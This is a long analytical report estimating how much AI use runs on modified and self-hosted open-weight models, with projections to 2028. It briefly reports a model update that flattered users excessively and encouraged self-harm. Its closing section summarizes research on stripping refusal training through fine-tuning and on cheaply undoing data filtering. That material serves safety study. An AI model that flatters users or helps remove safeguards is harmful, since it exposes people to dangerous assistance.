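Chinese tokens cost about 11% as much as foreign ones, based on prices that 金融界 reports. A million Chinese tokens would therefore cost roughly $0.08 if a million typical foreign tokens cost $0.70. At that price, China adds $480 million to total spending and $24 million to spending on modified models. Modified models then account for 1.4% of combined spending, compared with 4.5% of tokens. Self-hosted tokens would account for 0.3% if valued at the same prices, though nobody receives those payments. Both spending shares leave out apps, which people mostly use for free or by subscription.

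Modified models may be cheaper to run than the average open-weight model. Fireworks had just passed $1 billion in annualized revenue when it announced its 40 trillion tokens a day, so it earned about $0.07 per million tokens. Using that price for tokens from companies' modified models lowers the share of spending to 0.9%. The share also depends on whether spending means what customers pay Cursor for Composer 2 or what Cursor pays a host to run it. The estimate here is closer to the host's bill, which excludes whatever Cursor charges on top.

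### Published estimates

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of AI use that runs on modified open-weight models, or of how much of that use is self-hosted. Nagle and Yue's research comes closest, but it covers open-weight models in general. According to MIT Sloan, they calculated how much OpenRouter's users could save by switching to better open models, then extrapolated to the whole market using Menlo's estimate of its size, more than $35 billion. The same method would greatly underestimate the use of modified models because, as Activant points out, OpenRouter doesn't host fine-tuned models.

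Deloitte asked companies about four kinds of model: closed, open, packaged in purchased software, and "derivative", meaning fine-tuned or customized. Closed models were the most used, at 34% in technology, media and telecommunications and slightly less overall. If the four shares add up to 100%, the derivative share could be anything up to about a third. The derivative category also isn't limited to open-weight models, so even the exact share would not be directly comparable with the 5.7% here.

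### Why the low and high cases are too extreme

Multiplying the low ends of companies' new ranges gives 12% × 15% × 8% = 0.14% for modified, self-hosted use. Multiplying the high ends gives 9.0%. The resulting range is much wider than the input ranges. If each input has a 10% chance of being below its low end, and the errors are independent, there is only a one in a thousand chance that all three will be below their low ends. The product could also fall below 0.14% if one input were even lower while another was higher, but it would still seldom fall that far.

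A simulation handles this by drawing a random value for each of the three inputs, multiplying them, and repeating the process thousands of times. With 10,000 results sorted from lowest to highest, the 1,000th and 9,000th mark the ends of the 80% range. Values near the middle of each input's range are drawn more often than extreme ones, and a low value for one input is often paired with an ordinary or high value for another.

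There is a shortcut if the logarithm of each input follows a normal distribution. Each range above extends from the central value divided by a factor f to the central value multiplied by f. The factors are about 1.6 for o, 2 for m and 2.5 for h. For independent errors, the factor for the product is

F = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²))

This gives 3.4, so the 80% range for modified, self-hosted use is 0.33% to 3.9%. The chance that the true value is below 0.14% is under 2%. For all modified use, the formula needs only o and m, and gives 2.5% to 13%. A full simulation would also discard draws where m or h exceeds 100%, which is impossible but has about a 1% chance for each under this distribution.

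#### Correlated errors

The errors in m and h probably aren't independent. If m is higher than expected because Fireworks serves even more modified models, h will be lower, since those models are hosted. The errors could also be positively correlated, for example if surveys and hosts both miss the companies that run modified models privately. A correlation of ρ adds 2ρ·(ln f₂)(ln f₃) under the square root. With ρ = −0.5, the range for modified, self-hosted use narrows to 0.44–2.9%. With ρ = +0.5, it widens to 0.26–5.0%.

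Errors in o and m may also be correlated. If Menlo's respondents mistook Composer 2 for a closed model, both o and m could be too low, and a correlation of +0.5 would widen the range for all modified use to 2.1–16%. But if Menlo underestimated total open-weight tokens, o is too low and an m calculated from that total is too high, so the errors cancel when o and m are multiplied. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives the correct 80% range only if the errors are perfectly correlated.

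Applying the same method to every segment gives a range of roughly 2% to 10% of the world's tokens for modified open-weight models, and 0.4% to 4% for the self-hosted part. The calculation assumes that errors in different segments are independent, so the ranges would be wider if one mistake affected several segments.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how the two shares of all AI use, 4.5% and 1.1% in the central case, change when one input varies and the others stay at their central values. It ranks the inputs by their effect on the first share.

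| Input and range tested | Modified | Modified and self-hosted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' m, 15% to 60% | 2.9% to 7.8% | 0.7% to 1.7% |
| Companies' o, 12% to 30% | 3.3% to 6.4% | 0.8% to 1.4% |
| China's m, 3% to 30% | 3.7% to 6.8% | 0.8% to 1.7% |
| China's o, 30% to 80% | 4.1% to 5.2% | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| App volume, 3,000 to 9,000 trillion | 4.9% to 3.9% | 1.1% to 0.9% |
| Personal-device volume, 10 to 500 trillion | 4.5% to 4.7% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
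| China's volume, 5,250 to 15,000 trillion | 4.5% to 4.6% | 1.1% to 1.2% |
| Companies' h, 8% to 50% | No effect | 0.7% to 2.1% |
| China's h, 10% to 60% | No effect | 0.8% to 1.4% |

China's token total is disputed. Using 500 trillion tokens a day raises the world's open-weight share from 23% to 30%, but giving China more weight hardly changes the modified share, because the calculation assumes that modified models handle similar percentages of Chinese use (5%) and company use elsewhere (5.7%).

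That would change if Chinese companies modified models much more often. With China's m at 30%, switching to the higher token total raises the modified share from 6.8% to 8.9%. A simulation that varies the inputs together can show this interaction, which a table that varies one input at a time can't.

For modified use, a new measurement of companies' m would improve the estimate most. Knowing that m was exactly 30% would narrow the 80% range for companies from 2.5–13% to 3.6–9.0%, while knowing o exactly would narrow it only to 2.9–11%. For modified models that companies host themselves, h matters more, and knowing that it was exactly 20% would narrow the range from 0.33–3.9% to 0.5–2.6%.

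Percentages published by Fireworks and its competitors would help, but they would not cover private servers. An audit of companies' token logs could measure m and h together if it recorded who ran each model and whether anyone had retrained it. The sample would have to include the largest users. Activant reports that Meta's employees alone used 73.7 trillion tokens in thirty days, about 0.5% of all the company use in this estimate.

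## Projecting the share

Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 56% in August, an average of 11.25 percentage points a month. At that pace it would reach 101% in December. Forecasters avoid impossible results like this by projecting the log-odds of a share instead of the share.

### How log-odds work

If s is the share, its log-odds are

L = ln(s / (1 − s))

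L is 0 when the share is 50%, negative below that and positive above it. The same change in L moves the share far more near 50% than near 0% or 100%. A straight line in L therefore becomes an S-shaped curve in s that stays between 0% and 100%.

L rises in a straight line as long as open-weight and closed use each grow at a constant monthly rate. The fraction s/(1 − s) is the number of open-weight tokens divided by the number of closed ones. If open-weight use grows by a factor of a each month and closed use by a factor of b, the fraction grows by a factor of a/b and L rises by ln a − ln b, whatever the share is.

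On Vercel, L was −2.09 in April and 0.24 in August, a rise of 0.58 a month. One more step gives 0.82 for September. Converting back with

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

gives a share of about 70%. In October, heise online reported that the share had passed 70% for the first time, so the prediction was close. Three more steps give 93% for December, a month that Vercel won't be able to report in full until January 2027.

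September was an easy test, though. Some customers may never leave closed models, which would cap the share at some level K below 100%. Replacing 1 − s with K − s in the formula allows for this.

| Method | September 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line in percentage points | 67% | 101% |
| Log-odds | 70% | 93% |
| Log-odds with a ceiling of 80% | 66% | 78% |

The methods' predictions for September are so similar that one month's figure can hardly show which method is more accurate. Their predictions for December differ by up to 23 percentage points.

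The monthly steps have also been uneven. L rose by an average of 0.12 a month from December 2025, when the share was 7%, to April, then by an average of 0.60 a month from April to June, 0.32 in July and 0.82 in August. Someone who projected the December-to-April rate forward in April would have predicted 17% for August, less than a third of the actual share. Using log-odds keeps a projection between 0% and 100%, but it doesn't account for sudden changes such as DeepSeek's rise from less than 1% of the gateway's tokens to a quarter, which Vercel recorded between April and July.

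Changes like this are likely to recur. If Cawley's reported six-week half-life means that a model's traffic halves every six weeks, only 5% remains after six months. Any projection beyond mid-2027 is therefore mostly about models that don't exist yet.

### A slower projection from company surveys

Menlo's data on companies lead to a much lower forecast. 观察者网 reports that open-weight tokens grew 22.5-fold in the year to September 2026, while closed tokens grew 12.1-fold, so the ratio of open-weight to closed tokens grew by a factor of 22.5/12.1, or 1.86. An 11% share means 0.124 open-weight tokens for every closed one. A year of growth at the same rates would raise that ratio to 0.230, or a share of about 19%. A second year would raise it to 0.427, or about 30%.

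The log-odds of the open-weight share rise by 0.05 a month in Menlo's series and by 0.58 in Vercel's, about eleven times as fast. If Vercel's rate continued to the end of 2028, closed models would be left with about one token in 16 million, compared with just over half at Menlo's rate.

Part of the difference is timing. The Vercel calculation covers four months of unusually fast growth, but Menlo's two figures are a year apart and don't show when the growth happened. If the open-weight share among companies was still 11% in April 2026 and all the growth came in the next five months, L was rising by 0.12 a month by the end. Another year at that rate would bring the share to about 50% instead of 30%, so the same two surveys can support either forecast.

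The customers also differ. Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line, while large companies have contracts, approved suppliers and software built around a particular model. After the gateway's record day in August, Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, similarly said in a post quoted by Vaughan-Nichols that enterprise adoption was still early and that developers' tools needed adapting to work with any model. He expected more growth, though his view may reflect Vercel's interest in selling access to many models.

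L for the models Databricks hosts rose by 0.4 to 0.5 a month between July and early November, almost as fast as on Vercel. Databricks' customers are enterprises, so this is evidence against the idea that companies are simply slow to change. The figure leaves out requests sent to outside providers, so it may overstate the change in the companies' total AI use. But it is a good reason to treat Menlo's 30% for September 2027 as a cautious forecast rather than an upper limit.

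### How earlier expectations turned out

In a 2024 survey by the venture capital firm a16z, 46% of respondents preferred or strongly preferred open models. The firm estimated in the survey that closed models had 80% to 90% of the market in 2023. *Open-source AI is booming, but OpenAI's GPT-4 is still the big winner* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Sarah Wang, who co-authored the survey, as calling companies' testing of Llama and Mistral "maybe" a leading indicator of later use. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, told Goldman that companies would keep moving to open models even if closed developers released very smart ones. Wang was less certain and said that GPT-5 could "throw everything off".

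Menlo's estimate of the open-weight share then fell from 19% to 11%. Most of that drop came while the performance gap between open and closed models was widening, according to BigDATAwire. The executives' preference depended on open models being good enough, and they weren't good enough for most of the executives' work.

The 2024 respondents were wrong about customization too. Wang told Goldman that many enterprises found it very attractive to host a model fine-tuned on their own data. Large companies later turned to prompting instead.

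Forecasters who expected this decline to continue would soon have been wrong in the other direction. Another year of the same change in log-odds would have taken the share from 11% to 6%, but Menlo's next figure was 19%. In December 2025, Tunguz (2025) found that open models' share on OpenRouter was steady and that even drastic price differences didn't fully shift demand. Six months later, by his count, the share was 69%. Wang and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that predictions of a flatter market had failed and that an "emerging oligopoly" dominated. Their description was accurate at the time, but by summer open-weight use had begun to surge on the gateways.

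Newer predictions are hard to score. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a forecast that open-source models will "eventually handle 95%" of enterprise queries. The forecast has no date, and a share of queries can differ greatly from a share of tokens or spending. In a 2026 post, Tunguz expects enterprises to concentrate their spending on one or two vendors while startups turn to smaller, fine-tuned and open models. That would raise customized use among startups, but he gives no percentages. Nobody appears to have published a dated forecast of the share of AI use that runs on modified open-weight models.

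### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time it takes the best open-weight model to match an earlier closed one. Mozilla estimates it at 4.4 months using data from the research group METR. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months, using an index that combines many tests. Activant Capital estimated six months in August, because the leading open model, GLM 5.2, scored about as well as GPT-5.2 had half a year earlier.

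Mozilla finds that open models lag closed models by 4.4 months. Closed models' task length doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla also finds that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This prediction is fragile because Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and because the gap reopens whenever a closed developer releases a much better model.

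Open-weight models' lag also depends on the task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3, when released, led a public ranking for building websites but trailed Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, evaluators would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. The difference was larger in a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

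Open-weight use has probably risen because open models now lag closed ones by less. Menlo put the lag at nine to twelve months in mid-2025, and the open-weight share has risen since the lag narrowed. But the share could rise even if the lag stayed constant. Axios notes that most corporate AI work doesn't need the smartest model. Once open models can summarize support calls well enough, a closed model that does it slightly better has little advantage. Closed developers will keep their lead in token share only if new, harder work grows faster than existing work becomes easy for open models.

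The effect on customization is less clear, because better open models are a stronger base for retraining but also make it less necessary.

### Prices

DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 costs $5, according to Fortune (2026). GPT-5.5 is therefore about 36 times as expensive, though the two models differ greatly in ability. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, finds that closed models typically cost 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones.

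Its title adds that the gap "hasn't moved in three and a half years", which is too strong. The confidence interval ranges from the gap shrinking by 23% a year to growing by 86% a year. The analysis found no clear trend, but that doesn't show that the gap stayed the same. It also counts each model once, so a model that nobody uses affects the result as much as one of DeepSeek's.

Open-weight models can become more expensive. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. Open-weight models still set their record share on Vercel six days later, and their share kept rising in September. The price increase may have had little effect because most of the tokens agents use are input. If a tenth of a customer's tokens are output and each costs twice as much as an input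 token, output makes up 18% of the bill, and tripling its price adds 36% to the total. With a price gap as wide as the one between DeepSeek and closed models, most customers would still save money by staying with the open model.

Price cuts by closed developers are a greater threat to open-weight growth. OpenAI and Anthropic cut their API prices roughly in half, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries of a TechCrunch article. At Menlo's September averages, halving the closed price would reduce what an open-weight model saves from $0.57 to $0.22 per million tokens. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can set the market's prices without winning much of the market. If he is right, closed developers will respond to the success of open-weight models by lowering prices,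 which will partly limit that success.

Lower prices for closed models also make customization less worthwhile. If a company spends $200,000 training a small model to replace a closed one, and its saving per token falls from $0.57 to $0.22, it needs more than twice as many tokens to recover the cost.

### Decisions to release weights

Growth in open-weight use depends on a few companies continuing to give away models that are expensive to develop. Llama has gone without major updates and has fallen below 1% of the traffic that gateways route, according to Fortune. Its developer, Meta, now releases both open and closed models. In October 2026, according to Patience, it released its most capable model, Muse Wonder, as a closed product, and three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. He points out that Meta makes no money directly from either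 model.

Other developers have been more willing to release open weights. Tunguz lists two very large open-weight models from July 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling (975 billion parameters, released July 15) and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion, released July 16). But few companies can retrain or host models of this size. Even at four bits per weight, K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, as much as eighteen H100 accelerators have. Customization probably depends more on whether Alibaba and others keep releasing small models.

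If the leading developers stopped publishing weights, use of standard open-weight models would shrink first, because most gateway customers would move to newer closed models within months. Companies with retrained models could keep using them, but those models would gradually fall behind. The share of open-weight use that runs on modified models could then rise, even as both kinds of use declined relative to closed models.

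### Disputes over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Closed developers object because distillation lets competitors benefit from their research while paying only for the answers. Their terms forbid using outputs to build competing models, but this is hard to enforce when a developer can spread its requests over many accounts.

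The main uncertainty in this dispute is how much the open-weight share depends on distillation. If distillation explains most of the short capability lag, effective blocking would hurt open-weight models badly. If the lag doubled from 4.4 to 8.8 months, closed models could handle tasks three times as long as open ones can, up from 1.74 times. Blocking would change much less if Chinese developers owe their progress mainly to their own research. Outsiders can't settle this by comparing the models' answers, because models trained on the same public text can also give similar answers.

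Companies that customize models use distillation too. A firm that wants a small model to classify complaints can use a large one to label 50,000 examples, then train the small one on them. Stricter enforcement would make closed models riskier to use for this. But the effect on customization would probably be small, because a firm could use an open-weight model as the teacher, as DeepSeek did when it trained a Qwen model on the output of R1.

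### Distrust and interrupted access

In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance concerns as a challenge with open models. The figure was 27% in North America, 39% in South Asia and 18% in Greater China. These answers cover models from every country, so they don't measure distrust of Chinese models. Companies' behavior suggests that such distrust is limited. Fortune reports that more American enterprises are becoming receptive to Chinese models, and Chinese developers received 89% of what Menlo's respondents spent on open-weight models.

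That dependence makes open-weight use vulnerable to politics. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban on Chinese models over the summer and decided against it. A ban would cut the open-weight share of American companies' tokens from 19% to about 2%, assuming Chinese models had the same 89% share of open-weight tokens and companies moved all that work to closed models. The drop would be smaller if Meta, Nvidia or OpenAI released good replacements.

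Milder distrust affects who runs a model more than which model people use. A company that won't send data to DeepSeek's servers can run the same weights through an American host or on its own machines. Retraining is easier with either option than through DeepSeek's standard API, so distrust of Chinese services could raise the customized fraction of open-weight use while slowing the growth of open-weight use overall.

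Customers can also lose access to closed models, as they did to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. The effect on token shares seems to have been small. If the interruption had temporarily driven many users to open models, Anthropic's share should have recovered when the model returned on July 1. Instead, its share on Vercel fell two points that month, to 29.8%, while open-weight models gained seven points. Interruptions probably matter more to companies deciding whether to build a product around someone else's service. Owning a copy of the weights protects them from losing access to the model, and a company that already hosts its own model needs only training data and staff to customize it.

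### Growth in agents

Vercel reports that agents' share of its tokens roughly doubled to 59% in the six months to spring 2026. According to Menlo's report, agent traffic on OpenRouter has grown 37-fold since it overtook human traffic in February.

Suppose agents use open-weight models for 60% of their tokens and people for 20%. If agents go from processing half of all tokens to processing 80%, the open-weight share rises from 40% to 52% even if no one changes models. Longer jobs don't fully explain open-weight growth. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek also took first place on OpenRouter by number of requests on August 3, after Google had held it for 51 weeks.

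Agents divide the market. In July, for example, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending on coding.

Agents are also the factor most likely to raise customized use. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a form has the right entries, and reinforcement learning needs this kind of automatic scoring. Cursor and Cognition customized Kimi models for coding agents, which use so many tokens that even a small saving per token can pay for the training.

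### Whether customization is keeping up

The best growth figure for customized models comes from the hosting company Fireworks. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Fireworks said at its November conference that it was serving over 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customized models, more than twice as many as in the summer. Lambert treats this as one part of Fireworks' traffic and expects the total to be well above 100 trillion, whereas Fireworks' funding announcement gave 40 trillion as the total. The customized volume is near 40 trillion in both accounts.

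Open-weight use as a whole may have grown faster than customized use, which has more than doubled since the summer. Menlo's 22.5-fold annual growth equals 2.8-fold growth in four months. If "summer" means July and "more than twice" means only slightly more, the customized fraction of open-weight use is falling. If customized use grew 2.8-fold, the fraction is steady. Lambert calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise", and a single host's traffic doesn't include use on private servers. Still, these figures give no reason to assume that customized use is growing faster than other open-weight use.

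### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

The scenarios start from the worldwide estimate for late 2026, in which open-weight models process 23% of tokens and modified ones 4.5%. That puts m, the modified fraction of open-weight use, at 19%. Each scenario assumes a yearly change in the log-odds of the open-weight share and a value of m at the end of 2028.

| Scenario | Yearly change in L | Open-weight share | m | Modified share |
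| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed models pull ahead | −0.3 | 14% | 25% | 3.6% |
| Standard open models do routine work | +0.6 | 50% | 12% | 6% |
| Companies train their own | +0.6 | 50% | 35% | 18% |

In the scenario where closed models pull ahead, the leading Chinese developers keep their best weights private, the capability lag grows to about a year, and closed prices continue to fall. The log-odds fall about half as fast as in Menlo's 2024–2025 figures, and m rises because the remaining users mostly have strong reasons to own their models.

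In the scenario where standard open models do routine work, developers continue to release weights and the lag stays at four to six months. The yearly change of 0.6 is close to what Menlo recorded in 2026. m falls because most new open-weight use comes through ordinary APIs and better models make retraining unnecessary for many companies.

Companies train their own models in large numbers only if training services become much easier to use and most of the growth comes from agents doing work that software can score. In this scenario, open-weight use grows exactly as much as in the scenario where standard models do the routine work, but modified use is three times as high. The open-weight share alone therefore can't distinguish the two scenarios.

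Routine use of standard models is the most likely scenario, at perhaps 50%, because Fireworks' customized traffic doesn't seem to be growing faster than open-weight use and large companies have turned to prompting. The other two scenarios are at about 25% each. These probabilities are judgments about which scenario will be closest to what happens.

The uncertainty is wider than the table shows, because the starting figure of 4.5% could be from 2% to 10%. If the growth assumptions could also be wrong by a factor of 2.2 either way, the method used for the 2026 estimate gives an 80% range of about 2% to 19% around the 6% case. If about a quarter of modified use is still self-hosted, modified models on their operators' own machines would process around 1% of tokens in the case where closed models pull ahead, 1.5% where standard models do the routine work, and 4% where companies train their own.

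Use of modified models can grow substantially even if their share falls. If total token use grows only tenfold in two years, which is slower than either kind of corporate use grew last year, modified models will process eight times as many tokens as they do now, even if closed models pull ahead.

### Two forecasting questions

A good forecasting question names its data source, defines every term and covers the ways the source might change. OpenRouter suits a question about open-weight use because it publishes its rankings under a licence that lets anyone keep and share copies, and because its public catalogue marks open-weight models by their Hugging Face identifiers. In August 2026 Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, and a change of owner could end these practices.

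*What percentage of OpenRouter's tokens will go to open-weight models from December 4 to December 31, 2028?*

- Use the token totals that OpenRouter publishes for those 28 days, as they stand on January 8, 2029. Include input and output tokens, free or paid.
- Count a model as open-weight if its catalogue entry has a Hugging Face identifier and anyone who accepts its licence can download the full weights on January 8. Promised weights don't count.
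- Leave out models whose developers are still anonymous on that date, from both the open-weight tokens and the total.
- If OpenRouter publishes totals only for leading models, use those, provided there are at least 50.
- Otherwise the question is void. Vercel's index is not a substitute, because it counts different models.

A reasonable first forecast for the share is 75%, with an 80% range of 45% to 92%. The share was already 69% in June 2026, but it could fall quickly if developers cut prices or withhold weights.

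It is harder to ask forecasting questions about customization because no public source regularly reports its share of tokens. The closest available series is Menlo's estimate of the share of developers who do post-training, which was 6% in 2025 and 10% in 2026.

*What percentage of AI developers will Menlo Ventures report as doing post-training in 2028?*

- Use the 2028 figure in the first annual enterprise AI report that Menlo publishes between September 1, 2028 and March 31, 2029.
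- Accept Menlo's own definitions of "AI developer" and "post-training", even if they include fine-tuned closed models.
- If Menlo gives a range, use its midpoint. If it gives only separate figures for groups of developers, average them by number of respondents.
- Ignore corrections after April 30, 2029. If Menlo publishes no such figure by March 31, the question is void.

The share rose from 6% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. If its log-odds kept rising at the same rate, the share would reach 25%. A forecast of about 18% is safer, because sampling error may explain part of the rise.

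## Safeguards that stay in the weights after download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer see how people use the copies, ban abusive users, force an update or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes these options as "lost permanently" after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, which people download more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI cannot recall. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

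Some developers also publish separate filter models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, that screen requests and answers, but whoever runs the main model can leave the filter off. A company that hosts the model can still monitor its customers. On a private machine, the only safeguards sure to remain are those trained into the weights, and further training can weaken those too.

### Refusal training

During post-training, developers teach a model to decline harmful requests, typically by having people or another model compare possible answers and training the model to favour refusals. The model keeps the knowledge it would need to comply. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations of why later training undoes refusals so easily. Safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small fraction of the parameters. Further training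 also tends to pull a model back towards what it learned from its far larger pretraining data.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports an audit of 21 open-weight models in which Llama models produced less unsafe text but refused more harmless requests than DeepSeek and Qwen models. These differences held across model generations and sizes. Qwen is the most common base for public fine-tunes, so many customized models probably start with weaker refusals than Llama models have.

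In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals survive deliberate attempts to remove them. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion parameters, trying many settings for each. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means specific and convincing compliance. They kept only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a badly damaged model may comply with everything and still be of little help. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.93 in more limited trials, so the larger models were no better protected.

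Refusal training still matters for people who use a model as released, who account for about four-fifths of open-weight use in the worldwide estimate. It does very little to stop someone who knows how to retrain a model.

### Losing refusals by accident

Most companies that fine-tune a model want better answers for their business and have no interest in removing its safeguards. But in 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken refusals even when the training data contained nothing harmful. Later studies confirm the effect, though its size varies greatly.

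In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B scored an average of 0.35 for harmful answers after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. Both averages come from the settings that did the most damage, so a company that chose settings for its own purposes would probably weaken the safeguards less.

*SafeTune* (2026) includes a realistic case, a clinical assistant made by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. HarmBench and AdvBench in the table are collections of harmful requests.

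| Version | Refusals on HarmBench | Refusals on AdvBench | Score on a medical test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| After a repair to the weights | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |

The assistant failed to refuse 42.5% of HarmBench requests, up from 13%. A company that checked only medical accuracy would have noticed almost nothing. The repair took 2.9 seconds and restored about half of the lost HarmBench refusals, but at full strength the same repair cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. Companies therefore need to test a repaired model as carefully as a fine-tuned one.

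The choice of base model can matter as much as the fine-tuning data. *DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a common set of general instructions had no obvious effect on Llama 3's safety but severely damaged Qwen2.5's. Removing the riskiest fifth of the examples helped, though some models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares published medical models with the models they came from and finds that safety fell in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but rose in UltraMedical, so specialising a model doesn't have to make it less safe.

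Some kinds of training seem to weaken safeguards less than others. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on automatically scored mathematics and coding tasks preserved safeguards on five adversarial tests. Coding products account for a large part of customized use, so the loss of safeguards may affect a smaller share of tokens than of models. But Cursor also gave Composer 2 continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which this result doesn't cover.

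Companies can also protect a model's refusals during fine-tuning. With the method in *RefusalGuard* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B still refused about 95% of harmful requests after training on medical questions or general instructions. This helps only companies that know fine-tuning can weaken refusals and choose to use such a method.

Refusal rates can miss other damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, that still refused most harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. When they did answer, some produced threats and sexual insults that the original model had not.

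A company can also adopt a model whose safeguards were damaged by someone else's training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organizations may reuse public fine-tunes without repeating the original safety training. The risk is widespread, since about a fifth of the public fine-tunes that Laufer and colleagues traced were built on other fine-tunes.

Accidental loss of safeguards becomes more important as customized use grows. Casper and colleagues note that people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, so business customization adds little to what a determined person can obtain. But each company that fine-tunes a model risks weakening its safeguards. In the highest scenario for 2028, the share of AI use running on models whose refusals may have changed since the developer tested them would be four times what it is now. The consequences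 would depend on who can use those models. A public chatbot with weak refusals is a bigger problem than an internal tool that only summarizes support calls.

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and fine-tuning can make it accessible again. Developers can instead try to keep a model from learning dangerous facts by removing documents about them from the pretraining data.

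O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. Their filter first flagged the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. A small classifier could then clear the harmless ones, but the strictest version removed every flagged document. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

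To measure what the models knew, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the original questions right. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran another version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense showed no noticeable loss.

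O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the missing material, and found them more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Filtering is therefore the built-in measure with the best evidence of surviving ordinary business fine-tuning, at least for specialised knowledge.

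#### Information in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

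This matters because many applications attach documents or search tools to a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences but, for this reason, recommends against relying on it alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right documents could read them without a model, which limits how much the model adds. That argument is weaker if the model can combine many documents that a beginner wouldn't understand.

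#### The cost of undoing a filter

Ten thousand steps may cost little to run. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing, assuming suitable training data is at hand. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap and expect the data to be the main obstacle. The proxy dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to develop, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

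Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed protein families, which were still available, then restored almost all the lost performance for about $80 even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, which is somewhat encouraging for developers of larger models.

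#### What filtering can't remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Image models fit this pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a model trained on 1.5 million web images, after a filter had removed the unsafe ones, still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time in tests. Fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe images for every model, by about nine percentage points in two of them.

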